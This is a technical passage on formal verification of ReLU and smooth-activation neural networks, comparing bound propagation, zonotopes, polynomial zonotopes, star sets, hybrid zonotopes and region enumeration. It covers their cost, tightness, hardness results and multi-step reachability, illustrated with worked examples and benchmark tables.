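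In the example, the inputs of the first layer have the exact ranges [−1, 2] and [−2, 1]. For s, the usual slopes (1 for y₁ and 0 for y₂) give f ∈ [−0.8, 0.4], as the previous section found, so s ∈ [−0.4, 0.8]. The upper bound on v now starts from w₁ + w₂. Both coefficients are positive, so the chords apply:

v ≤ 2(s + 0.4)/3 + (0.8 − s)/3 = s/3 + 8/15.

Substituting s = 0.4 − 0.4y₁ − 0.8y₂ gives v ≤ 2/3 − 2y₁/15 − 4y₂/15. Both coefficients are now negative, so the lower lines y₁ ≥ x and y₂ ≥ 0 apply, giving v ≤ 2/3 − 2x/15. The largest value of this bound on [−1, 2] is 0.8, at x = −1. The lower bound is −0.4, although v is never negative.

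The starting row a can describe any combination of outputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that, to show one output exceeds another, it is better to bound their difference than to bound each output separately. Terms the two outputs share then cancel during the substitution, before the software replaces any neuron by a line.

### Optimising the slopes

Every slope αᵢ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the software can search for slopes that give a better final bound. *Fast and Complete* does this with gradient steps, a method later papers call α-CROWN. Each unstable neuron has its own slope, and the bound is differentiable almost everywhere with respect to these slopes. Each step moves the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound, then resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. The bound is sound at every step, so the software can stop at any time.

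For the upper bound on s in the example, the slopes α₁ and α₂ give

s ≤ 0.4 + (0.8α₂ − 0.4α₁)x.

At the usual slopes (1, 0), the worst state is x = −1, where the bound equals 0.4 + 0.4α₁ − 0.8α₂. Its gradient is (0.4, −0.8). One step of size 0.5 against the gradient gives the slopes (0.8, 0.4). At these slopes the coefficient of x is zero and the bound is 0.4, which is exact. With s ∈ [−0.4, 0.4], the two chords of the second layer are (s + 0.4)/2 and (0.4 − s)/2. They sum to 0.4, so the upper bound on v is also exact.

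According to *Fast and Complete*, Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that the slopes serve as the dual variables of the linear program over the triangles, the multipliers that combine the program's constraints into a bound. If the bounds l and u of the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best slopes therefore give the same result as the linear program. But the slopes also affect l and u. α-CROWN can tune these hidden bounds together with the output bound, so it can give a tighter result than a linear program that keeps them fixed. The table shows both effects.

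| Method | Bounds on s | Bounds on v |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | [−0.4, 0.4] | [0, 0.4] |
| Intervals | [−1.2, 0.4] | [0, 1.6] |
| Zonotope | [−0.4, 0.4] | [0, 0.4] |
| Backward, usual slopes | [−0.4, 0.8] | [−0.4, 0.8] |
| Backward, slopes tuned for v only, or linear program with the same bounds on s | [−0.4, 0.8] | [0, 0.67] |
| Backward, slopes tuned for s and v | [−0.4, 0.4] | [0, 0.4] |

The zonotope does as well as the best backward method in this example, but it may do worse in others. Its band has a fixed slope, which the previous section showed to be a poor choice for some outputs.

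### What each method costs

For a network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues derive that CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ operations. To bound the n neurons of layer k, CROWN multiplies an n × n coefficient matrix by k weight matrices in turn, which takes on the order of kn³ operations. Summing over all m layers gives m²n³. The other orders in the next table come from counting multiplications in the same way.

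| Method | What it stores | Order of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Two numbers per neuron | mn² |
| Zonotope, no order reduction | Up to n more generators after each layer | m²n³ |
| Zonotope with at most q generators | An n × q matrix | mn²q |
| Backward substitution for all neurons | Coefficients of the current layer | m²n³ |
| Backward substitution for one output, with hidden bounds from intervals | One row of coefficients | mn² |
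| Linear programs over triangles | Up to mn extra variables | Two programs per neuron |

For six layers of 50 neurons, mn² is 15,000 and m²n³ is 4.5 million. An unreduced zonotope and full backward substitution have the same order of growth unless the number of inputs is much larger than mn. If many neurons are stable, the zonotope needs less work. The order-reduction row leaves out the work of choosing which generators to merge. Linear programs have no such simple count because the number of iterations depends on the problem.

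Zhang and colleagues compared the methods by computing how far an image can change before the bounds no longer prove that a classifier's answer stays the same. Tighter bounds certify a larger change. On small networks, solving linear programs for every neuron took orders of magnitude longer than the fast methods. On larger networks, CROWN, which chooses the lower slope by area, certified changes 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin, which uses parallel lines, but took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. CROWN needed about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

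Bound propagation also runs well on graphics processors because, like evaluating or training a network, it consists mostly of matrix products. *Fast and Complete* uses bound propagation on these processors in place of most of the linear programs in a search that splits neurons, and reports a roughly tenfold speedup over earlier searches based on linear programs.

The annual competition for verification tools gives some indication of how the methods compare on a wide range of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranked seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines backward substitution with optimised slopes. PyRAT and CORA, which rely on zonotopes, came third and fourth, and the star-set tools NNV and nnenum came fifth and sixth. However, the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the bounding method, because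 all of these tools also split the problem into smaller ones, and they ran on different hardware. Scores also add up over benchmarks, and CORA entered only nine, whereas α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered all of them.

### Measuring tightness

The simplest measure of tightness is the width of the enclosing interval divided by the width of the exact range. For v, interval propagation has a ratio of 4 and the zonotope a ratio of 1. With several outputs, researchers often compare volumes instead. Volume ratios grow quickly with dimension. An enclosure that is 10% too wide in each of ten coordinates has about 2.6 times the volume of the exact box. The ratio is also undefined when the exact image has zero volume, as with a line segment in the plane.

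Computing the exact image often takes too much computation, so many comparisons estimate it from a sample of inputs, which usually misses the extreme outputs. For example, the values of f at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 span only [−0.6, −0.2], which is half the true width. The interval enclosure [−1.6, 0] therefore appears to be four times as wide as the exact image, when it is twice as wide. Because a sampled range can never be wider than the true one, it always makes an enclosure look at least as loose as it is.

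This doesn't hold for the volume of a shape drawn around the samples. If the true image is L-shaped, the convex hull of a few samples can be larger than the image itself, and an enclosure may then look tighter than it is. Samples can still reveal software errors, because a single sampled output outside the enclosure proves that the enclosure is wrong. Xie and Alanwar checked each of their certified runs against 200,000 samples and found no such output, which supports the implementation but does not replace the proof of soundness.

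### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

The triangle is the smallest convex region containing the graph of one ReLU between l and u, so a method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex region cannot give tighter bounds than the linear program over triangles with the same l and u. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier, after the title of the paper by Salman and colleagues. Optimising slopes can reach the barrier, and tighter hidden bounds can shrink the triangles, but the output bounds can still be loose even when every l and u is exact.

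Two neurons are enough to show this. Let p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ both range over [−1, 1]. Each ReLU's input ranges over exactly [−2, 2], so the chords give

p + q ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2,

and the linear program returns 3 as the upper bound. The true maximum is 2. The chord of p is too high in the middle of its range and so is the chord of q, and at x = (1, 0) both errors occur at once.

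A constraint that involves both neurons removes the gap. The function p + q is convex in x and equals x₁ + 1 at all four corners of the square. A convex function on a square lies on or below any affine function that matches it at the corners, so p + q ≤ x₁ + 1 for every state. Adding this inequality to the linear program gives the exact maximum of 2. Useful constraints are hard to find because a layer with hundreds of unstable neurons has a huge number of pairs and larger groups. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds by adding cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that every true state satisfies.

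### Polynomial zonotopes

Another way past the barrier is to use nonconvex regions. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) enclose each unstable neuron in a band around a parabola. A polynomial zonotope generalizes a zonotope by multiplying some generators by products of powers of shared coefficients, such as α₁² or α₁α₂, instead of giving each its own coefficient. For instance, the points (α, α²) with α in [−1, 1] form an arc of a parabola, which is not convex. The remaining generators have independent coefficients and represent the approximation errors.

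For ReLU, Kochdumper and colleagues choose the parabola that touches zero at z = l with slope zero and passes through (u, u). It simplifies to

g(z) = u(z − l)²/(u − l)².

The software then finds the smallest and largest difference between ReLU(z) and g(z) on [l, 0] and on [0, u]. These differences are quadratic functions, so their extremes lie at the ends of the intervals or where the derivative is zero. For l = −1 and u = 1, the parabola is (z + 1)²/4 and the difference ranges over [−0.25, 0], so the band is half as high as the ordinary zonotope's. The advantage disappears if u is much larger than |l|. For l = −1 and u = 9, the parabolic band has a height of about 1.87 and the ordinary one 0.9. The software can compute both and keep the narrower one.

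In the two-neuron example, the parabolas are (x₁ + x₂ + 2)²/8 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)²/8, and each difference ranges over [−0.5, 0]. The mixed terms x₁x₂ cancel in the sum, which leaves

p + q ≤ 1 + x₁ + (x₁² + x₂²)/4 ≤ 2.5.

This upper bound is tighter than the triangles' bound of 3 but looser than the exact value of 2. The lower bound is −1, worse than the triangles' 0, because the approximation errors of the two neurons add up.

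The representation grows much faster than an ordinary zonotope because squaring a sum produces the square of every term and the product of every pair. By the formulas of Kochdumper and colleagues, a set with ten shared and ten independent generators has 65 shared and 165 independent ones after a single quadratic step, before the software adds the errors of the individual neurons. They therefore recommend order reduction after each layer of a deep network. Straight bands are an alternative for the later layers, since they create no products. Finding the exact range of a coordinate would also take too long, so the software uses a quick over-approximation.

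Kochdumper and colleagues plotted enclosures and exact images for random networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 hidden neurons. The polynomial zonotopes followed the non-convex outline of the image, while the zonotopes and star sets filled in its concave parts. They also ran their method on five pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a safety property, using parabolas in the first two layers, straight bands in the other four, and splitting of the input set where necessary. Each pair took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds on the same machine as the competition tools. The star-set tool nnenum was faster on four of the five pairs, at 0.05 to 0.08 seconds, and slower on the fifth. These times to prove a property don't show how tight the enclosures were.

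CROWN can also replace some of the lines in backward substitution with quadratic functions, but maximizing the result over the input set is then generally a non-convex problem. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the upper bounds linear and allowing quadratic lower bounds only for neurons that enter with a negative coefficient.

### Chebyshev polynomials for smooth activations

Xie and Alanwar keep the polynomial zonotope but change how the polynomial is chosen. Their method targets smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which many controllers use. It approximates them with a Chebyshev interpolant, which matches the function at points spread over the whole interval. Other tools usually use a Taylor polynomial, which fits the function at the centre of the interval. Both methods are sound because the software adds a proven bound on the error.

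The choice between Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials matters on wide intervals. The sigmoid becomes infinite at ±πi, so its Taylor series around zero converges only within distance π of zero. On [−4, 4], the degree-10 Taylor polynomial has a largest error of 3.46, although the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. The Chebyshev interpolant of the same degree has a largest error of 0.00044. Raising the degree increases the Taylor error and reduces the Chebyshev error.

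The gain is smaller on complete networks. For random layers of 16 tanh neurons, the Taylor enclosure was 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev enclosure when each neuron's input ranged over [−0.5, 0.5], and 45.7 times as wide for [−6, 6]. After two to four layers, the ratio settled at about 1.3. The Chebyshev enclosures were then 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide as the true output range, and the Taylor enclosures 1.7 to 2.1 times. Both methods compute their coefficients in a number of operations proportional to the square of the degree, so the tighter bound needs no more computation at equal degree. In one test on a damped oscillator, the Chebyshev method handled the starting set in one piece, while the Taylor method had to split it in two and took twice as long.

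The Chebyshev version doesn't help with ReLU networks. Xie and Alanwar found no difference between the two methods on a system with a ReLU controller (a ratio of 1.000), and the Chebyshev version did slightly worse on single ReLU layers (ratios of 0.85 to 0.89). ReLU has a corner at zero, which no single polynomial can match exactly.

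## Exact images by splitting on activation patterns

Software can avoid relaxation error by splitting the starting set of states wherever an unstable neuron's input is zero. The network is affine on each part, so the exact image of the starting set is a union of polytopes (bounded polyhedra), one for each on/off pattern that occurs in the set.

Xiang and colleagues describe the pieces of a whole layer. Let Z be the set of inputs to the layer's ReLUs, and let P be the diagonal matrix that has a 1 for each neuron that is on. The inputs with this pattern are the points z in Z with Pz ≥ 0 and (I − P)z ≤ 0, and their outputs are Pz. The image of Z is the union of these pieces over all 2ⁿ matrices P. The next affine step maps each piece exactly, and the next ReLU layer cuts it again. (The paper's formula for patterns with both on and off neurons leaves out the final multiplication by P, so it returns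 a piece of Z instead of its image. The paper's drawing of the same case is correct.)

### The running example cut into pieces

The two-layer version of the running example computes s = f(x) + 0.4 and then v = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), for x in [−1, 2]. The first-layer neurons y₁ and y₂ switch at x = 0, and the second-layer neurons w₁ and w₂ switch where s = 0, at x = −0.5 and x = 1.

| States | Neurons that are on | s | v |
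|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −0.5] | y₂, w₂ | 0.4 + 0.8x | −0.4 − 0.8x |
| [−0.5, 0] | y₂, w₁ | 0.4 + 0.8x | 0.4 + 0.8x |
| [0, 1] | y₁, w₁ | 0.4 − 0.4x | 0.4 − 0.4x |
| [1, 2] | y₁, w₂ | 0.4 − 0.4x | −0.4 + 0.4x |

Four neurons have sixteen possible on/off patterns. Four patterns cover the intervals in the table, three occur only at single states (−0.5, 0 and 1), and nine never occur. Each of the four intervals has the image [0, 0.4], so the exact image is one interval that the software stores four times. Overlaps like this are common, and finding and merging them takes extra work.

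### Star sets that split as they go

As *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* describes, the software splits a star set of points c + Vα at neuron j by making two copies. In the "on" copy, it only adds the inequality that coordinate j is at least zero. In the "off" copy, it adds the reverse inequality and sets entry j of c and row j of V to zero. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* notes that applying an affine map to a star set takes less computation than applying it to a polytope stored as a list of inequalities.

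In the example, x = 0.5 + 1.5α with α between −1 and 1. The first neuron cuts this star at α = −1/3. A linear program can confirm that the second neuron's input has a fixed sign on each half, so the software doesn't cut again for that neuron and keeps two stars instead of four. The second layer cuts one of them at α = 1/3 and the other at α = −2/3.

The coefficients mean the same thing in every layer, so the inequalities on a final star also describe the states that lead to it. If the star contains an unsafe output, the software can recover every state that produces one. The shared coefficients also help in a closed loop with a linear plant. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool based on star sets, uses one set of coefficients for both the plant's state and the controller's output, so the plant's step preserves the relation between them.

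The number of stars can double at every unstable neuron. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which applies star sets to images, gives a worst case of 2ᴺ stars for a ReLU layer with N input pixels. A larger starting set can also lead to more splits, since it is more likely to cross the surfaces where neurons switch (*Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2021).

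### Storing the cases as binary variables

The software can also describe all the cases at once, using the variable δ in the exact ReLU encoding, which was also used earlier to derive the triangle. The encoding's inequalities force y = z if δ = 1, and y = 0 and z ≤ 0 if δ = 0. Bounding an output then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be integers.

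Solvers for such programs don't always have to try every pattern. In the earlier example, with p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the square [−1, 1]², the triangles give an upper bound of 3 on p + q, and the true maximum is 2. The solver first fixes p's neuron. With p off, the linear program returns 2, and the state (1, −1) attains this value, so the solver doesn't need to split q in that branch. With p on, the program returns 3, so the solver splits q as well, and both cases return 2. The solver finishes with three cases instead of four. On larger networks, a solver can discard many more patterns this way if the bounds are tight.

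A hybrid zonotope includes the binary variables in the description of the set. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, 2023) define it as a constrained zonotope with additional generators whose coefficients must be −1 or 1. With m such generators, it is a union of 2ᵐ constrained zonotopes, some of which may be empty.

Their construction for one ReLU starts from the parallelogram in the (z, y) plane with corners (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a), where a is large enough that z always lies in [−a, a]. A copy shifted left and down by a touches the original only along the segment from (−a, 0) to (0, 0), the "off" half of the graph. A copy shifted right by a touches it only along the segment from (0, 0) to (a, a), the "on" half. A binary coefficient selects one of the two copies, and their intersections with the original parallelogram together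 form exactly the graph of ReLU on [−a, a].

Representing a network with N neurons takes 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and 3N constraints. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so it needs 1,200 continuous generators, 300 binary generators and 900 constraints. Ortiz and colleagues emphasise that this size grows only linearly with N, whereas the number of stars can grow exponentially. They also note that the software can reuse the representation when the starting set changes.

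Even with a compact description, finding the range of one output or checking whether the set contains an unsafe point requires solving a mixed-integer program over the same patterns, which can take a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that this limits hybrid zonotopes to small networks for now.

One remedy is to limit the number of binary variables. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* uses binaries only for unstable neurons, ranks these neurons by the area of their triangle relaxation, −ul/2, and relaxes the lowest-ranked ones until the number of binaries is within a chosen limit. If the limit is high enough, the result is exact.

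The accuracy lost through relaxation depends on the encoding. In the construction of Ortiz and colleagues, letting the binary coefficient take any value between −1 and 1 turns the ReLU's graph into the triangle with corners (−a, 0), (0, 0) and (a, a). Relaxing both neurons in the example above therefore gives the bound 3 again. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) proves that relaxing every binary in its own encoding gives the convex hull of the reachable set, the tightest convex enclosure. It adds that this doesn't hold for hybrid zonotopes in general.

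### Marching from region to region

The activation regions cover the state space without gaps, so software can also start in one region and move to its neighbours. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) does this in four steps.

1. RPM evaluates the network at a state inside some region and records the on/off pattern.
2. The pattern gives one linear inequality in x for each neuron. RPM maximises the left side of each inequality subject to the others, which takes one linear program. If the maximum stays within the inequality's limit, the inequality is redundant and RPM drops it. Those that remain correspond to the region's facets, the flat faces it shares with its neighbours.
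3. RPM crosses each facet by changing the state of the neurons that switch there. All other neurons keep their state.
4. It adds the patterns it has not seen before to a list and repeats the process until the list is empty.

In the example, suppose RPM starts at x = 1.5. The first region is [1, 2], and its only inner facet is x = 1. Both w₁ and w₂ switch there because s and −s are zero at the same state, so changing only one of them would give a pattern that no interval has. The next region is [0, 1]. Crossing x = 0 switches y₁ and y₂ and also changes the formula for s, so the second layer's switching point moves from x = 1 to x = −0.5. RPM must therefore recompute the inequalities of later layers in every region.

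Within a region the network is a single affine map, so the image of the region is a polytope and the whole image is the union of these polytopes. RPM can stop as soon as one of them contains an unsafe output. If it runs out of time, the polytopes it has already computed are still usable, whereas earlier exact methods, according to Vincent and Schwager, gave no usable result until they had processed the last layer. RPM also uses little memory, because it can move finished regions to disk and keep only their activation patterns in memory.

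Listing the regions also reveals the error that sampling missed in the faulty system h, which is the running example with a small tent added. The pieces of h on [−1, 1] meet at −0.59, −0.55, −0.51 and 0. With V(x) = |x|, the change V(h(x)) − V(x) is affine on each piece, so its largest value on each piece is at an endpoint. It is therefore enough to check six states, the four meeting points and the ends −1 and 1. At −0.55 the change is +0.09, so V increases there.

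### How many regions there are

All three approaches can take time that grows with the number of regions, although a mixed-integer solver may discard many regions without examining them. In the worst case, the number of regions is exponential in the number of neurons, even if the network has a single scalar input. For example, the function t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on [0, 1]. A network of 20 neurons can apply t ten times, which produces a zigzag with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear pieces.

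Typical networks have far fewer regions than this worst case. Vincent and Schwager find that a network with N neurons and p inputs has closer to Nᵖ regions than 2ᴺ. One of their networks, with random weights, two inputs and 20 hidden neurons, has 166 regions out of about a million possible patterns. *Hyperlyve* cites a result by Hanin and Rolnick that the expected number for random networks is on the order of Nᵖ/p!, which is 200 for this network. This estimate is polynomial in N for fixed p, but the power grows with p, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the estimate by 4 for two inputs and by 256 for eight.

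*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that regions have at most 2p neighbours on average, where p is the input dimension, however wide or deep the network is. This is the number of neighbours a cube has in a p-dimensional grid. The theorem excludes special weights, such as those that make more than p switching surfaces meet at a point. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 neurons, so each region has 300 inequalities, but on average at most ten of them are facets. The total work therefore depends mainly on the number of regions. Nobody has a reliable shortcut for predicting that number, and computing it exactly is #P-complete even for one hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as any NP problem.

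### What the hardness results mean

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input in a given polytope that violates a given linear property is NP-complete. *Hyperlyve* credits the result to the 2017 paper on the solver Reluplex and to later work by Sälzer and Lange. The problem is in NP because, given the on/off pattern of a violating input, a linear program can find such an input in polynomial time. It is also as hard as any other problem in NP, so unless P = NP, every complete verifier, including those that use star sets, binary variables or marching, takes more than polynomial time on some networks. A particular network may still be easy to verify, and the result doesn't apply to sound methods that may return an inconclusive answer.

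*Hyperlyve* proves that when a candidate Lyapunov function V is a ReLU network, checking that V is positive away from the origin is co-NP-complete, and so is checking that V decreases. This means that, in each case, deciding whether some state violates the condition is NP-complete. One violating state is enough to show that a candidate fails, but a proof that it passes may have to cover every region.

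The two proofs show that the conditions are hard to check for different reasons. V is affine on each region, so its minimum over a bounded region is at a vertex. Given a list of all the vertices, checking that V is positive takes time polynomial in the length of the list, so the hard part is producing the list. For the decrease condition, the proof starts from a quadratic function on a single polytope, for which Murty and Kabadi showed in 1987 that finding a nonnegative value is NP-complete. It then constructs continuous-time dynamics for which ∇V(x)·f(x) equals that function. If f is quadratic, checking the decrease condition can therefore be hard even on a single region, so having a list of regions doesn't make the problem easy. If f is affine on the region, a single linear program is enough. The proof also assumes that a computer can evaluate f exactly at a given state, which is true of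 polynomials with rational coefficients but not of every smooth function.

In discrete time, if f and V are both ReLU networks, then V(f(x)) − V(x) is also a ReLU network, and deciding whether any x violates the decrease condition is in NP.

### Hyperlyve's enumeration and its timings

*Hyperlyve* speeds up marching by working through the layers as a tree. The first layer's neurons cut the domain into regions, and the second layer cuts each of these into smaller ones. Because each smaller region lies inside its parent, different processor cores can march inside different parents without sharing a list of visited regions. After crossing a facet, the software solves one linear program to find the largest ball that fits in the new region. Quickhull, a convex-hull program, then finds all the region's facets and vertices at once, replacing the separate linear programs for each neuron. In the worst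 case, the computation Quickhull needs for m inequalities grows as m to the power ⌊p/2⌋, so this step suits systems with few states.

The march also works when many switching surfaces meet at the origin, as they tend to for a piecewise-affine Lyapunov function V. The origin must be a vertex of some region, because otherwise V would be affine along some line through the origin, and since V is zero at the origin, it could not be positive on both sides. *Hyperlyve* handles this degeneracy by switching all neurons that share a facet together, and reports that RPM returns wrong results on such networks.

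However, the algorithm skips any region whose largest inscribed ball is smaller than a tolerance. The proof that it finds every region doesn't account for this, so very thin regions could go unchecked.

The *Hyperlyve* team compared its software with RPM and Relucent, the enumeration tool that accompanies Gaines and Bi's paper. All three ran on a 64-core processor, with a limit of one hour per run. Times are in seconds and exclude start-up and precompilation. The estimate Nᵖ/p! is added for comparison.

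| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers × neurons | Nᵖ/p! | Regions found | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 5 × 128 | 640 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 7 layers, 1,064 in total | 566,000 | 280,217 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 77.6 |
| Lorenz Lyapunov function | 3 | 2 × 24 | 18,400 | 8,222 | wrong result | 19.8 | 4.8 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 3 × 16 | 18,400 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
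| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 × 50 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| SIS6 Lyapunov function | 6 | 3 × 8 | 265,000 | 284 | wrong result | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 × 64 | 2 × 10¹² | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 2 × 256 | 10¹⁷ | 6,370,164 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 940.2 |

On the ACAS Xu network, *Hyperlyve* was about 150 times as fast as Relucent and 44 times as fast as RPM. It enumerated the 6.37 million regions of Rejoin in under 16 minutes, while Relucent and RPM both ran out of time. RPM was faster on L-Index and LunarLander, and Relucent was faster on SIS6. *Hyperlyve* took 4.6 seconds on all three of these small networks, which suggests a fixed overhead. These are the *Hyperlyve* team's own measurements. Much of the speedup probably comes from using many cores at once, so it would likely shrink on a machine with fewer cores.

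The region counts are within a factor of three of the estimate for networks with up to three inputs. For networks with five or more inputs, they are smaller than the estimate by a factor of hundreds or more. The estimate is for random networks, but most of these networks are trained, and their regions are counted only within a bounded domain. LunarLander and Rejoin both have eight inputs, but Rejoin has four times as many neurons and almost 9,000 times as many regions. It is therefore hard to predict whether enumeration will finish from the number of inputs and neurons alone.

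For stability, *Hyperlyve* enumerates only the regions of V, because decrease in continuous time depends on the gradient of V and the value of f at the same state. In its own tests, this was usually faster than bounding V and f together. A discrete-time check also needs V(f(x)) to be affine on each region. Those regions come from the deeper network formed by the layers of f followed by those of V, which can have many more regions than V alone.

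## Enclosing the state over many time steps

To follow the system over many steps, the software can enclose the image of the starting set under f, take that enclosure as the new starting set, and repeat. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) calls this recursive analysis. It is sound by induction, because if a set contains every state the system can be in after k steps, any enclosure of its image contains every state after k + 1 steps. Each step bounds one copy of the network, so the work per step stays the same. The weakness is that each step also propagates the unreachable points in the previous enclosure.

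### The wrapping effect

A linear system in the plane shows how much this can loosen the enclosure. Let x⁺ = 0.9·R(45°)x, where R(45°) rotates the plane by 45 degrees, and start from the box [−1, 1]². Each step multiplies every state's distance from the origin by 0.9.

After one step the true set is a square standing on one corner. Its corners lie on the axes at distance 0.9·√2 ≈ 1.273 from the origin, so the smallest box around it is [−1.273, 1.273]², which has twice its area. Recursive analysis then rotates the whole box, including the four corner triangles outside the true set, and draws a new box around the result. The box's radius grows by another factor of 1.273, to 1.62. After two steps the true set has turned 90 degrees and is an upright square of radius 0.81.

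| Steps | Largest coordinate in the true set | Radius of the recursive box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.273 | 1.273 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 2.62 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 124 |

This growth is called the wrapping effect. Each step doubles the box's area relative to the true set, so after ten steps the ratio is 1,024. Each box is already the smallest one that contains the image of the previous box, so a more precise network verifier would not help.

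For any linear system x⁺ = Ax, the centre-and-radius rule multiplies the vector of radii by |A| at each step. The true set shrinks to the origin if all eigenvalues of A have magnitude below one, but the boxes shrink only if the same is true of |A|. In the example, the eigenvalues of A have magnitude 0.9 and the largest eigenvalue of |A| is 1.273, so the boxes grow even though the true set shrinks. Over-approximation errors don't always grow. In the one-dimensional running example, interval arithmetic encloses the image of [−1, 2] in [−1.6, 0], which is twice the true width. All states are then at or below zero and both neurons are stable, so each further step multiplies the interval by exactly 0.8. The enclosure stays twice as wide as the reachable set but shrinks with it.

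The shape of the enclosure also matters. A zonotope represents the rotated set exactly, because an affine map takes a zonotope to another zonotope. So does a polygon with eight faces, four parallel to the axes and four at 45 degrees, because the rotation maps these eight directions onto each other. Chen and colleagues saw a similar improvement on a network that approximates a two-dimensional oscillator, where recursive enclosures with eight faces were much closer to the best available ones than boxes were. In higher dimensions it is hard to know which faces to use. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) adapts the faces to the system instead of fixing them in advance. Zonotopes also lose some accuracy over many steps, because every unstable neuron adds a generator at every time step, and order reduction encloses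 the surplus generators in boxes.

### Unrolling the network

One-shot analysis avoids the intermediate enclosures. Applying f repeatedly to x₀ for t steps gives an unrolled network t times as deep as f, and the software bounds its output directly over X₀. If a disturbance acts on the system, its values at all t steps become additional inputs. For the rotation, ten steps reduce to the single matrix 0.9¹⁰·R(450°), and the centre-and-radius rule gives the exact radius, 0.349.

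One-shot analysis uses more information than recursive analysis, and Chen and colleagues prove that it is at least as tight when the verifier is what they call separable. A separable verifier minimises a linear function of the output under constraints that describe each layer, and the constraints of different layers share no auxiliary variables. Exact mixed-integer programs, linear programs that use the triangle relaxation, and backward substitution with fixed bounding lines are all separable.

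The proof compares two optimisation problems. The one-shot problem requires a single trajectory starting in X₀ to satisfy the constraints of all layers at once. In the recursive problem, the middle state only has to lie in a polytope, which the software found earlier by minimising a fixed list of linear functions. Every solution of the one-shot problem satisfies the constraints of the recursive problem, because its middle state lies in that polytope. The one-shot minimum is therefore at least as high, which makes it at least as tight a lower bound. The same argument covers the upper bounds and any number of intermediate states.

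The argument assumes that each layer has the same constraints in both problems. In practice, the constraints depend on each neuron's bounds l and u, which the software computes during the analysis. The argument still holds for triangles, because one-shot analysis yields tighter l and u, and tighter bounds give a triangle that lies inside the old one. With backward substitution and the area rule, however, tighter bounds can switch a neuron's lower slope from 0 to 1. The new region then isn't contained in the old one, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

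Forward linear bounds fall outside the theorem altogether. They carry a lower and an upper affine function of the network's input from layer to layer, and Chen and colleagues found that on the oscillator network they gave looser boxes in one shot than recursively. A small example suggests why. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) − 1,

which equals ReLU(x) on [−1, 1]. Starting from [−1, 1], the system is in [0, 1] after one step and stays there. With a lower slope of 0, forward bounds give 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ (x₀ + 1)/2, so x₁ lies in [0, 1], which is exact. Recursive analysis now treats x₁ as a fresh input. On [0, 1] all three neurons are on, the copies of x₁ cancel to leave f(x₁) = x₁, and the result is again [0, 1]. One-shot forward analysis keeps only the two functions of x₀ for each neuron. The upper bound on x₂ combines the upper functions of the first two neurons with the lower function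 of the third, which gives x₀ + 1, and the lower bound is −(x₀ + 1)/2. The enclosure is [−1, 2]. Backward substitution adds up the coefficients of x₁ before it replaces x₁ by a line, so it returns [0, 1] in one shot.

### What unrolling costs

The computation needed for full backward substitution grows with the square of the network's depth. One-shot analysis of T steps therefore takes about T² times as much computation as analysis of one step, while recursive analysis takes about T times as much. The gap is larger with linear programs, because the programs for late layers include every earlier layer.

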